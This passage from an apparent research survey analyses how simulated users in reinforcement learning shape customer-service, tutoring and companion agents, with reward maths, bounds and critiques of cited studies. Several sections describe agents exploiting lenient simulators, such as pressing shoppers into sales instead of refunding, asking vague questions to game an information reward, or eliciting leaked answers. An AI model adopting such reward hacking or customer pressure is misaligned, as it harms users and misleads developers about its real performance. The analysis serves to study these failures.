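A simulated shopper that yields to each push with probability 0.5 and never leaves has $y = 0.5$, $l = 0$ and $s = 0.5$. Pressing this shopper earns an expected 0.9375 from sales and 0.025 from refunds, or about 0.96. A person who yields with probability 0.05 and leaves with probability 0.3 has $s = 0.65$. Pressing this person earns about 0.12 from sales and 0.07 from refunds, or 0.19, and about 70% of such customers leave by the end of the fourth push. An immediate refund earns 0.4 from either customer, so training with the simulator rewards pressing even though the agent would earn more from people by not pressing at all.

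The simulator in this example is lenient in two ways, since it yields too readily and never walks away. Separating them gives four cases:

| Value of pressing (immediate refund = 0.40) | Never leaves | Leaves with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yields with probability 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Yields with probability 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

If a simulated shopper is as stubborn as a person but can't leave, the agent still earns more by pressing (0.51) than by giving the refund immediately. It loses nothing by pushing once more, because it can still give the refund afterwards. In general, pressing beats a refund worth $r$ when $y$, the probability that the user yields, is greater than $l\,r/(1-r)$, where $l$ is the probability that the user leaves. For a person who leaves with probability 0.3, the threshold is 0.2. For a simulator that never leaves, it is zero, so any chance of yielding is enough.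 Making simulated users more stubborn therefore only partly fixes the problem if they can't end the conversation.

GRPO can also turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. If the agent presses the customer and makes a sale in four attempts (reward 1) and immediately issues a refund in four others (reward 0.4), the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be almost exactly the same if the refund earned 0.95. Setting a refund's reward close to that of a sale therefore doesn't weaken the push towards selling within such a group. For training not to favour pressing, a refund has to earn at least as much as pressing does on average.

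An end-state check reverses the effect of the simulator's leniency. The reward is 1 if the shopper gets the refund and 0 otherwise, so an agent that refunds at once always gets full reward. An agent that presses four times gets it only if the shopper is still refusing at the end, which happens about 6% of the time with the yielding simulator and 18% with the real customer. The lenient simulator therefore discourages pressing more strongly than a real customer would.

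These calculations show which behaviour the reward favours, but GRPO can reinforce pressing only if the agent tries it during training. The persuasion experiments discussed later test whether trained agents press in practice.

### A bound on the gap between simulated and real users

The Fudan paper offers a general result about how far an agent's reward with a simulated user can differ from its reward with real ones. It considers an agent that stays fixed and a conversation of $H$ turns, numbered from 0, each with a reward of size at most $R_{\max}$. The simulator's error $\delta_i$ at turn $i$ compares the probabilities of each possible reply from the simulated user and from a real one, and adds up the absolute differences. It is 0 if the two users behave identically and 2 if they never give the same reply. The error is an average over the conversations that the agent has with real users.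 The theorem is

$$\left|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}\right| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ are the agent's average total rewards with each kind of user.

The proof tracks $\Delta_t$, the distance between the distributions of conversations that real and simulated users have produced by turn $t$. This distance starts at 0. At each turn, the new replies add at most $\delta_t$, and existing differences can't grow, because applying the same random process to two distributions never moves them further apart. So $\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \delta_t$. An error at turn $i$ can therefore affect the reward at that turn and every later one, $H - i$ turns in all. If the error is $\delta$ at every turn, the errors, each counted once for every turn it can affect, sum to $\delta H(H+1)/2$, which is why the paper says that simulator errors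 accumulate quadratically.

The bound gives little information about most of the training described here. With five turns, an error of 0.2 at each and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is 0.2 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 3.0. If the agent could earn up to 1 at every turn, this would rule out some possible gaps between the two averages. But if the only reward is a final one between 0 and 1, the averages can't differ by more than 1 anyway, so a bound of 3.0 adds no information. The paper's own experiments use a single final reward and up to seven rounds of conversation. With seven rounds, the error per turn would have to be below about 0.036 for the bound to be less than 1.

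For a single final reward, the same argument gives a smaller result. Only the completed conversation earns a reward, so each error counts once:

$$\left|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}\right| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \delta_i$$

This grows linearly with the length of the conversation and is 1.0 in the example. For a reward between 0 and 1, it can be halved to 0.5, because summing absolute differences counts any shifted probability twice, once where it is removed and once where it is added.

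Earlier work on the "simulation lemma", a result about agents that learn in an inaccurate model of their environment, supports the linear version. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the error as growing with the square of the task's length, while Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls the growth linear. The growth is quadratic if the maximum reward per step is fixed, and linear if the maximum total reward is fixed, as it is in a conversation with one final score.

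In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) explain that adding up errors gives such large numbers because, after enough steps, the sum exceeds the total probability of 1. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions. If the error is at most $\delta$ in every situation, at least $(1 - \delta/2)^t$ of the probability still overlaps after $t$ steps. With an error of 0.2, the overlap after five replies is at least $0.9^5$, or 59%, so the average rewards can differ by at most 0.41. This limit is still loose, since an agent that succeeds in 80% of simulated conversations could succeed in as few as 39% of real ones.

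These results are all upper limits, so a large bound doesn't show that the real gap is large. The Fudan paper overstates its result when it calls an accurate simulator "a fundamental mathematical requirement". The bound also counts differences that have no effect on the reward. In the Carnegie Mellon comparison, GPT-4o's share of polite turns was about 34 percentage points above people's. If two users differed that much after the same messages, politeness alone would give an error of at least 0.67 per turn, even if they accepted and refused the same offers.

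A more useful form of the lemma takes this into account. Jiang first states it as an equation, in which the value of what follows determines how much each difference in the replies counts. For a conversation with one final reward, it becomes

$$J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \text{sim}}V(u) - \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \text{real}}V(u)\Big]$$

Here $V(u)$ is the agent's expected reward after the reply $u$ if the simulator plays the user for the rest of the conversation, and the outer average is over conversations with real users. A "please" that doesn't change the expected reward contributes nothing, while a reply that turns a likely refund into a sale contributes a lot. Unlike the bound, the equation shows whether the simulator is too easy or too hard.

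In the invented headphones example with an agreement reward, the four pushes contribute 0.311, 0.210, 0.146 and 0.107, which add up to the 0.774 difference between 0.963 with the simulator and 0.189 with people. Later pushes contribute less because fewer real customers are still in the conversation.

The theorem also applies to a fixed agent, and training changes the agent. An agent that always refunds the headphones at once never sees how the shopper responds to pressure, so the simulator's replies to pressure add nothing to its measured error. Once the agent starts pressing, the simulated shopper's replies to each push differ from a person's by 0.9 out of a possible 2. A developer who measured the simulator's accuracy with the original agent would have missed this error. Training makes the problem worse because GRPO steers the agent towards situations in which the simulated user gives more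 reward than it should.

Lobel and Parr show that the agent that does best in an inaccurate model can fall short of the best possible agent in the real environment by at most the sum of two gaps. Each gap is the difference between one agent's reward in the model and its reward in reality. For the headphones, the best agent with real customers refunds at once, and its gap is 0. The agent that does best with the simulator presses four times, and its gap is 0.774. The loss is therefore at most 0.774. The actual loss is 0.21, the difference between the 0.4 that a refund earns and the 0.19 that pressing earns with real customers.

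## What does an agent learn when the user reveals its goal at once?

A simulated user that states its whole goal in its opening message can teach an agent to stop asking questions, because the agent has no reason to ask any. If the user instead waits for a question but reveals its whole goal in response to any question, the agent can learn to ask vague ones, because it has to ask but doesn't have to ask carefully.

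Suppose the headphones shopper accepts whatever exchange the agent proposes, so that an agent that doesn't know about the $100 limit sells it the $110 pair and fails the end-state check. The agent can ask nothing, ask one vague question ("Is there anything else I should know?"), or ask specifically about features, price and what to do if nothing fits. Its reward is then:

| Simulated shopper | Agent asks nothing | Agent asks a vague question | Agent asks specific questions |
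|---|---|---|---|
| States its whole goal in the opening message | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| States its whole goal in reply to any question | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| States only the facts the agent asks for | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the shopper in the bottom row gives the agent a reason to learn which questions matter.

In the top row, every attempt has zero advantage, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages questions. Some rewards break this tie by penalizing questions. Qian and colleagues got their best average results with a reward that shrinks the later it arrives in the conversation. Suppose each extra turn multiplies the reward by 0.95, and the agent asks a needless question in four of eight successful attempts. Those four receive 5% less reward, so GRPO gives them an advantage of −1 and the other four +1. An agent trained this way with a shopper that states everything up front learns to stop asking questions,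 and it will also not ask them of a person who mentions only that the headphones need exchanging.

An agent can also learn to ask too many questions if its score depends on how much the user reveals. A simulated shopper that never tires will answer ten questions as fully as one. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, describe this problem in tests of companion agents, chatbots that people talk to for emotional company. With an over-cooperative simulated user, a chatbot can score well by asking many questions, without making the user any more willing to talk.

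### Training on a reward for information

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reports vague questions appearing as a form of simulator exploitation. The researchers trained a small model, the clarifier, to work alongside a τ-bench agent. After each tool call, the clarifier decides whether to ask the user something. Its reward measures how much the reply helps it predict the user's true goal:

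$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the text of the goal, $L$ is its length in tokens, $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ is the question and $A$ is the user's answer. An agent that asks nothing earns 0.

In an invented example, the clarifier asks a simulated headphones shopper about its price limit, learns only that, and gets a reward of 0.3. If it asks a vague question instead, the shopper reveals its whole goal and the reward is 0.9. Training therefore favours the vague question, even though it would get the least out of a real customer, who might well reply "No, that's everything."

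The researchers report that the clarifier tends to exploit the reward in this way when the simulator is too helpful, so they trained it against a strict simulator that reveals task information only in response to specific, relevant questions. The trained clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. The agent's success rate rose from 16.5% to 18.3% on retail tasks and from 13.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks.

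These gains amount to about two tasks in each domain. The agent also had little to gain from better questions, because even with the full goal from the start it succeeded in only 20% of retail tasks and 16% of airline tasks. The paper gives no results for a clarifier trained with the helpful simulator, so the evidence that the strict simulator prevented exploitation is the researchers' own account.

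### When one model writes both sides

Before simulated users became common in reinforcement learning, many researchers generated practice dialogues by having a single model write both speakers' lines. This was a more extreme version of the problem, because neither speaker had to find anything out. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with giving each speaker its own model and private information. Its tasks came from Sotopia, a set of 90 social scenarios in which two characters have separate goals, such as selling a chair for $100 and buying it for $80.

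GPT-4 scored how far the characters achieved their goals, and gave significantly higher scores when one model wrote both characters than when each had its own model. In one task, two strangers had to work out which friend they had in common. The single model brought up the right name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate models. In one sample, a character makes small talk at a party and then asks whether the other knows Jacob, the friend they share. In a bargaining task, the single model reached a deal in 94% of conversations and separate models in 30%.

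The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 single-writer conversations and tested it with only its own character's information. It made a deal 93% of the time, which they attribute to an agreeable style rather than better negotiating. It barely improved on the mutual-friend task. It named a friend early, as in the training conversations, but no longer had the information needed to choose the right one.

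If a single writer produces both sides of the headphones dialogue, it would have the agent suggest a refund immediately, because the writer knows the user's price limit. A model trained to imitate such dialogues learns to guess. Reinforcement learning with an end-state check would penalize wrong guesses, as long as the simulated user did not reveal its limit.

Later systems mostly use separate models for the user and the agent, as τ-bench does, and some also control what passes between them. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains medical agents on simulated patients, hides the agent's reasoning and tool calls from the patient model so that the patient can't accidentally confirm the diagnosis the agent is considering. A separate user model can still volunteer its goal. *Doctor-R1* (2025) uses a judge to filter out simulated patients that disclose everything at once, because it treats them as a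 source of misleading training data. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) starts 75% of its training conversations with a passive patient and an empty history, so the agent has to ask for the information.

Customer-service simulators can have the user disclose a fact when the agent asks for it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) splits each hidden goal into a fixed opening request and a list of facts that the user releases only on request. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) is stricter. If a question touches on several facts but precisely matches only one, the user gives only that one. If the agent repeats a question, the user can reply that it has already answered.

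### Disclosure that the agent has to earn

A customer's price limit isn't a secret, so one direct question should be enough. People guard their feelings more closely. Liu and colleagues built a simulated user for testing companion agents that reveals more only if the chatbot has treated it well. Each simulated person has a list of things it might say, which the list sorts into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. The simulated person also has a level from 0 to 4, which the chatbot can't see and which limits how deep the person may go:

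| Level | What the chatbot must have done | Deepest material allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: opening | Nothing | Surface facts |
| 1: asked or natural | Asked a relevant open question, or let the topic come up naturally | Surface facts |
| 2: felt heard | Reflected or named a feeling accurately, without judging it or overriding it with advice | Feelings |
| 3: felt safe | Kept this up for at least two exchanges in a row | Feelings |
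| 4: earned deep trust | Also received a disclosed feeling without avoiding it or lecturing | Deep vulnerabilities |

A language model or an annotator sorts each of the chatbot's messages into one of eight types, and fixed rules then update the level:

- A message that makes the person feel heard raises the level to 2 if it was lower.
- A message that makes the person feel safe raises it to 3, but only from level 2.
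- A message that earns deep trust raises it to 4, but only from level 3.
- Sustaining the current closeness, or rushing into advice, leaves the level unchanged.
- A bland message lowers the level to 1 if it was higher.
- Judging or lecturing the person, or touching on one of their listed sore points, lowers the level by one and triggers a retreat.

The eight types don't include asking a question, so a chatbot can't reach the deeper material through questions alone. None of the types raises the level from 0 to 1, so a conversation can reach level 1 only by falling back from a higher level. This matters little because levels 0 and 1 allow the same material.

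When the simulated person retreats, they become slightly withdrawn and deflect, for example by joking about the subject, playing it down or talking about something else. Regaining trust takes longer than losing it. One lecture at level 3 drops the person to level 2, and the chatbot then needs two successful messages, in the right order, to reach level 4.

At level 4, a bland reply drops the person to level 1, while a lecture drops them only to level 3. Liu and colleagues chose this so that a chatbot couldn't keep someone's deep trust through a long run of perfunctory replies. But at level 1, a bland reply doesn't lower the person's level and a lecture still lowers it by one, which the researchers call a defect that a later version should correct.

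The worked example is a woman whose parents keep pressing her to meet possible husbands. She complains about this in her first message. She laughs off the subject of wanting a partner until she feels heard, and then she may admit that she does want one. At level 4 she may reveal her fear of ending up alone, but she may also never mention it, since the level permits the disclosure without requiring it. If the chatbot begins by arguing that her parents mean well, it upsets her and she shares only the surface facts.

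### Checking the gate by replay

Because the rules are fixed, a program can replay a finished conversation and check whether the simulated person followed them. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labels each of the chatbot's messages with one of the eight types. The program then applies the same rules to these labels to work out the level after every message. Suppose the labels are "felt heard", "felt safe", "lectured" and "deep trust". The level rises to 2, then to 3, and falls back to 2. It stays at 2 after the fourth message because a message can earn deep trust only from level 3. If the woman now talks about ending up alone, the program flags a premature disclosure.

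Liu and colleagues also had the same simulated people talk to a well-behaved chatbot and to one that deliberately touched sore points. A simulated person scored +1 if they revealed feelings only to the well-behaved chatbot, 0 if both chatbots got equally far, and −1 if they revealed feelings only to the bad one. An untrained 235-billion-parameter model averaged +0.14 in English, so how much it revealed hardly depended on how the chatbot treated it. Training raised the average to +0.68.

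The training data combined about 13,000 real conversations with a larger set of synthetic ones. Raters judged the companion agent's behaviour good in only 2.28% of the real conversations before filtering, which made them a poor source for the gate. In the synthetic conversations, the researchers kept a simulated person fixed and varied the chatbot's behaviour across six scripts, including one in which it behaves well, damages the relationship and then repairs it. A model labelled each message, and the rules decided how much the simulated person could reveal.

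In Chinese, simulators trained only on synthetic conversations averaged +0.61, and those trained only on real ones averaged +0.08. Nearly all of the gated behaviour therefore came from the synthetic conversations, though the two simulators also differed in their number of training steps.

### What removing the gate changed

Liu and colleagues tested whether the gate affects a benchmark by having several simulators talk to the same 12 companion agents and comparing the resulting leaderboards. They estimated ordinary variation by rerunning the benchmark's existing simulator with a new random seed.

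| Change to the simulated user | Largest move in the ranking | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 1 place | Baseline for chance variation |
| Gate descriptions removed from its training data | 3 places | No detectable change for any agent |
| Replaced by GPT-5.1 with a prompt | 2 places | Every agent's score rose by 0.521 points |

Removing the descriptions changed the agents' ranking without detectably changing any agent's score. Prompting GPT-5.1 to simulate the user kept the ranking close to the original, with a correlation of 0.972, but the scores were no longer comparable with earlier ones. The new simulated user was easier on every agent, which a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed.

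Liu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark depends on the gate, but their experiment deleted only the text that explained each person's gates and left the gated conversations in the training data. The simulators still learned to open up selectively. On the 122-billion-parameter model, the difference in disclosure score was only 0.047, which the researchers count as equivalent. The ranking therefore moved by three places even though the measured gating barely changed.

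Some of that movement could come from training two simulators separately, because re-running one finished simulator doesn't capture that variation. The smaller simulator, with 35 billion parameters, also had the gate descriptions, but its ranking correlated with the original at 0.853, compared with 0.993 for the larger one.

The replay check is also partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge. The judge can see which items the list marks as deep, so the check tests whether the simulator followed its specification rather than independently measuring how much the simulator revealed. The judge's labels for the chatbot's messages are not very consistent either, with an agreement score of 0.427, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

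Real users only partly behave as the ladder predicts. Deep material appeared more often in their conversations after a gate had opened, but the gate did not predict how deep a user eventually went. An apparent link between the gate and eventual depth shrank from +0.490 to +0.150, and lost statistical significance, when separate judge calls rated the chatbot and the user.

People may also tell a machine things they would hold back from another person, which the ladder doesn't allow for. Qian and colleagues found real users more forthcoming than a simulator in a very different setting, a guessing game. GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people volunteered hints, and an agent trained with simulated users succeeded in 78% of games with people and 61% with GPT-4o. The participants were treating the game as cooperative, so this doesn't mean that customers volunteer their price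 limits, but a simulated user can be more withholding than people are.

Liu and colleagues trained the simulated users but not the companion agents, so their comparisons show how disclosure affects evaluation on a leaderboard, not what a chatbot would learn from it.

### Training with less forthcoming users

No published experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical agents, some with a user that volunteers its goal and others with a user that waits for questions, and then tested each agent with both kinds of user. The nearest studies make the user less informative in other ways.

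*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained models to recover missing details by asking questions. Some simulated users were patient, and others could end the conversation early. Training raised the share of missing details the models recovered by 38 to 58 percentage points. But models trained with impatient users had no clear advantage in later conversations with impatient users.

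Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, changed how much of the user's reply reached the agent. They split each reply into sentences and replaced some at random with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated user didn't know that anything had gone missing, and its goal and knowledge stayed the same. The researchers trained agents with GRPO on τ²-bench retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. Success rates (%) for the larger agent, Qwen3.5-4B, were:

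| Agent's training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% masked | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Every agent did worse when replies were incomplete, but training with incomplete replies didn't reliably help. The largest gain on masked ToolWOZ replies was 2.5 points, while three runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. The agent trained with full replies did best on τ²-bench even when the user's replies were incomplete.

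Asking more often didn't help either. Warning agents in the prompt that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a masked reply, but success rose only 1.9 points for the untrained agent and fell 1.2 points for the one trained with full replies. The timing of questions mattered more. Bao and colleagues went back to 150 points where masking seemed to have removed a needed fact, and continued each conversation in different ways. Restoring the original reply raised success by 11 points. Asking for a repeat once, at that point, recovered 41% of this gain, while asking after every masked sentence recovered 12%. Among the 105 cases that passed a check, the single request recovered 25%.

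This is some evidence against the idea that less informative users automatically teach agents to ask better questions. It doesn't settle the question for early disclosure, because a masked reply shows the agent that something is missing. When a shopper hasn't mentioned a price limit, the agent has to realise for itself there might be one.

The way GRPO assigns credit may explain part of the result, because it gives a question that recovers a missing date no more credit than a pointless repeated search in the same conversation. Bao and colleagues' method has the agent write down what the task needs and what is still missing, then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. A smaller agent trained this way, only with full replies, succeeded in 72.9% of ToolWOZ tasks when 40% of sentences were masked. An agent of the same size trained with GRPO on masked replies succeeded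 in 72.0%, so changing how the agent received credit worked about as well as changing the user.

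## What does an agent learn when the user accepts wrong answers?

An agent gets no practice fixing wrong answers if the simulated user accepts them, and it can skip the task if the user leaks the answer. A simple calculation shows how much each fault matters when a check sets the reward and when the user's approval does.

### What checking and repairing are worth

Suppose an agent's first answer is right with probability $q$. If it is wrong, the user accepts it anyway with probability $a$, which ends the conversation. Otherwise the user objects, and the agent repairs the answer with probability $c$. If a program compares the final answer with the correct one, the average reward is

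$$V_{\text{check}} = q + (1-q)(1-a)\,c$$

If the reward is the user's approval, the accepted mistakes count as successes too:

$$V_{\text{approval}} = q + (1-q)\big[a + (1-a)\,c\big]$$

A user that leaks the answer fits the second formula even when a program does the checking. In that case $a$ is the probability that the user responds to a wrong answer by stating the right one, which the agent copies. With invented values of $q = 0.6$ and $c = 0.5$, the two skills are worth:

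| Simulated user and reward | Average reward | Gain from raising $q$ by 0.1 | Gain from raising $c$ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects; checked answer | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Accepts 90% of mistakes; checked answer | 0.62 | 0.095 | 0.004 |
| Accepts 90% of mistakes; user's approval | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Leaks the answer after 90% of mistakes; checked answer | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

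When the reward depends on a check of the final answer, a user who accepts wrong answers makes learning to repair mistakes almost worthless, but nearly doubles the value of getting the answer right the first time. The agent has more reason to check its work before answering because it won't get a second chance. It loses that reason only if the reward is the user's approval or if the user leaks the answer.

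### Training on documents and maths problems

The Fudan University paper *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* reports the main experiment on this kind of leniency. Its agent, Google's small open model Gemma-3-4B, helped a user rewrite an article in one task and tutored a simulated student through hard problems from a maths dataset in the other. Only the final document or answer earned a reward. Editing was scored with BLEU, which measures how many of the word sequences in a text also occur in a reference text. For maths, a language model judged whether the answer matched the reference.

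The researchers trained one agent on stored conversations, where it only wrote replies to a fixed history. This is static training. They trained two others in live conversations with Qwen2.5-7B playing the user. One of these simulators had only a prompt, and the other had also gone through fine-tuning on example conversations. The tests used 200 held-back problems or documents for each task:

| Agent's training | Maths accuracy (%) | Editing BLEU | Editing length (thousand tokens) |
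|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2.47 |
| Static | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3.09 |
| Live, prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4.00 |
| Live, fine-tuned simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2.27 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, which the paper's checklist describes as evaluation runs. They therefore measure how much an agent's score varies when the test is repeated, not how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the agent.

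The agent trained with the prompted simulator scored seven points higher on maths than the untrained one. Even if that simulator accepted wrong answers, the agent learned to give more right ones, as the formula for checked answers predicts. Fine-tuning the simulator added 2.2 points, or about four problems out of 200. That is less than the 3.4-point variation in the other agent's score, so it is weak evidence that the simulator's faults mattered for maths.

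The difference is much clearer in editing. The agent trained with the prompted simulator scored 8.5 points below the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and about six points below the untrained agent. It also wrote 62% more than the untrained agent. The paper claims that live training "consistently outperforms" static training, but its editing results contradict this, and its discussion of the claim cites only the maths scores.

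The editing result looks like simulator exploitation, in which an agent gains reward from quirks of its simulated user without getting better at the task. BLEU was both the training reward and the test score, so a drop at test time suggests the agent learned something that worked only with its training partner. For example, it could have learned to get the prompted user to reveal passages of the reference article, which were in that user's prompt. But the agent could also have learned to write long drafts, since extra text that doesn't match the reference lowers BLEU. Unstable training is another possibility. The paper includes no editing transcripts or record of the reward during training, either of which would help separate these explanations.

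### Who played the user in the test

All the users in these conversations were simulated. At test time the user was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the simulators used in training. The Fudan paper calls the evaluation independent because the agent did not encounter this simulator in training.

But Qwen3-235B, which played the user in the test, had also written the user's side of the conversations used for fine-tuning, 1,860 for maths and 16,028 for editing. The paper's main text describes these as real human interactions, but according to its appendix, Qwen3-235B produced them by talking to the untrained agent. The fine-tuned simulator had therefore learned to imitate the test user, and the agent trained with it had in effect practised for the test. The agent's better score shows that training against an imitation of the test user helps, but it isn't evidence that the simulator behaved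 more like real people. Qwen3-235B also judged the maths answers, both in training and in the test.

Qwen3-235B isn't obviously a better stand-in for people than Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was correcting. Zhou and colleagues included both in their comparison with human participants on τ-bench, where Qwen3-235B scored 71.1 on the overall index and Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5. On reactions to errors, the dimension closest to this question, Qwen3-235B scored 56.3 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.8. That measure counts phrases rather than responses to verified mistakes, so the gap is only suggestive, but it doesn't support treating Qwen3-235B as the human reference.

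The paper also reports a "proxy human" result of 89.7% on maths, which the researchers describe as the untrained agent talking to a simulated user that knows the reference answer. The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher, and the researchers suggest that it learned more than a single human stand-in could have taught it. However, an untrained agent's score is not a ceiling for a trained one, and the paper doesn't explain why the proxy result was seven points higher than the untrained agent's score in the main test.

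### Acceptance and leakage in the transcripts

The Fudan paper reports severe sycophancy in prompted simulators, including blind acceptance of wrong answers and early leaks of the reference. It gives no count of either behaviour, before or after fine-tuning, and no transcript of a prompted simulator doing either.

The three case studies in its appendix compare the untrained agent with the agent trained on the fine-tuned simulator. Both talk to the test user, which objects to mistakes. In one case, the untrained agent has to find where $\sqrt{\sqrt{x^2-16}-3}$ is defined, and it wrongly merges the two constants into $x^2-19$. The user points out that the −3 lies outside the inner root, but the agent repeats the error despite several more corrections in a 14-turn conversation. The trained agent gets the problem right in its first reply. These cases show that the agent learned to solve problems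 sooner, which helps with any user, but they don't show how a prompted simulator treats errors.

The trained agent solved 29 problems that the untrained one had failed. Its net gain was only about 18 problems out of 200, so it must have failed around 11 that the untrained agent had solved. The paper doesn't discuss these failures.

One of the successes contains a mistake that nobody caught. The problem asks for the probability that two numbers from 1 to 5 have a sum greater than their product. The trained agent claimed that $x + y > xy$ is equivalent to $(1-x)(1-y) > -1$, but the correct condition is $(1-x)(1-y) < 1$. The agent's version holds for all 25 pairs and would give a probability of 1, but the agent listed nine pairs and gave the correct answer, 9/25. The judge compares only the final answer, so the conversation earned full reward even though it would have taught a real student a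 false rule. The paper praises the algebra as a strategy that emerged from training.

The prompt for the simulated user also deliberately allows it to accept some errors. It says that a less knowledgeable user "might not notice incorrect statements" and tells the model to avoid copying the target directly. The researchers used the same prompt to generate the fine-tuning conversations, so the fine-tuned simulator learned from a user that was allowed to miss mistakes.

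The paper is also inconsistent about how it aligned its simulator. The method section describes fine-tuning the simulator to reproduce the user's turns. The related-work section and the conclusion describe a reward from a discriminator, a model trained to tell real users from simulated ones. An appendix lists the discriminator as future work, so the results in the table come from fine-tuning alone.

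Leakage is hard to prevent in this kind of set-up because a user needs to know the right answer to object reliably to a wrong one. *VitaBench 2.0* limits its simulated user to minimal feedback and predefined replies, which suits a test of whether an agent can infer preferences, but a user that has to criticise a draft can't be restricted this way. Checking the final state doesn't reveal the leaks. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for building more reliable simulated users, gives examples in which the user takes a shortcut that breaks its instructions and the database still ends up correct. With the weakest combination of simulator and model, the success check's false positive rate reached 64.7%.

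### How often simulated users object to mistakes

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) directly compared simulated users with real ones in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. They took 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT, and had simulators write the next user message at 9,484 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled which of the real and simulated messages criticised the assistant.

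| Simulator | Share of users' criticisms that the simulator also made | Share of the simulator's criticisms that users also made |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 37.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 72.8% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 65.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on real users' messages | 63.3% | 94.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B, the model prompted to play the user in the Fudan experiment, missed most of the criticisms that people made, but it also objected where people hadn't. People had criticised the assistant at 3,464 of the 9,484 points. If the percentages cover all 9,484 points, the model objected at about 38% of the points where people had objected and about 30% of the others, so its complaints had little to do with theirs. The 14-billion-parameter version complained at about 68% of the points that people had let pass. An agent trained with either model would get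 criticism that had little to do with the quality of its answers.

People's criticisms aren't a perfect record of mistakes, since users miss errors and also complain about things like formatting. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, separated the two by having a language model judge whether the assistant was right. The study used WildChat conversations in which the assistant had either disputed or endorsed a position that the user had stated. Among users who replied, the share who pushed back was:

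| Assistant's reply | Real users | Simulated user (GPT-6 Luna) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes the user, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Disputes the user, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses the user, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

This simulated user accepted far fewer errors than people did, and even argued against the position it was supposed to hold. For example, one real user claimed that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the claim, but the simulated user objected that the apparent delay was an artefact of the coordinates. Huang compares the simulated user to an expert checking facts. This is evidence against the idea that sycophancy makes every simulated user accept mistakes, and it suggests that newer models may accept fewer mistakes than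 real users do.

The finding has limits. Huang made this split after seeing the data, and the model that judged correctness came from the same family as the simulator, so "incorrect" partly means incorrect according to what that family knows. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the disputes, the gap for incorrect ones remained, at 27% for people and 50% for the simulator. The conversations were also general chat about opinions and facts, where the simulator could draw on what it knew, whereas a simulated shopper can't use general knowledge to notice that the agent has ordered the wrong lamp.

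A simulator's own knowledge can hide the agent's mistakes as well as expose them. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave simulated pupils a wrong answer caused by a particular misconception, followed by feedback that addressed that misconception, addressed a different one, or only marked the answer wrong. The pupils corrected themselves at similarly high rates in all three cases. A tutor rewarded when pupils correct themselves would therefore earn about as much for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one.

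In customer service, Seshadri and colleagues found that agents left out or misstated required information at a rate of 31.4% with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% with human users, depending on the group. One possible reason is that people ask again when they don't get the figure they wanted, but the researchers didn't test this. They suggest instead that simulated users follow their instructions so precisely that the agent is responsible for more of the remaining failures.

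### Using the user's verdict as a reward

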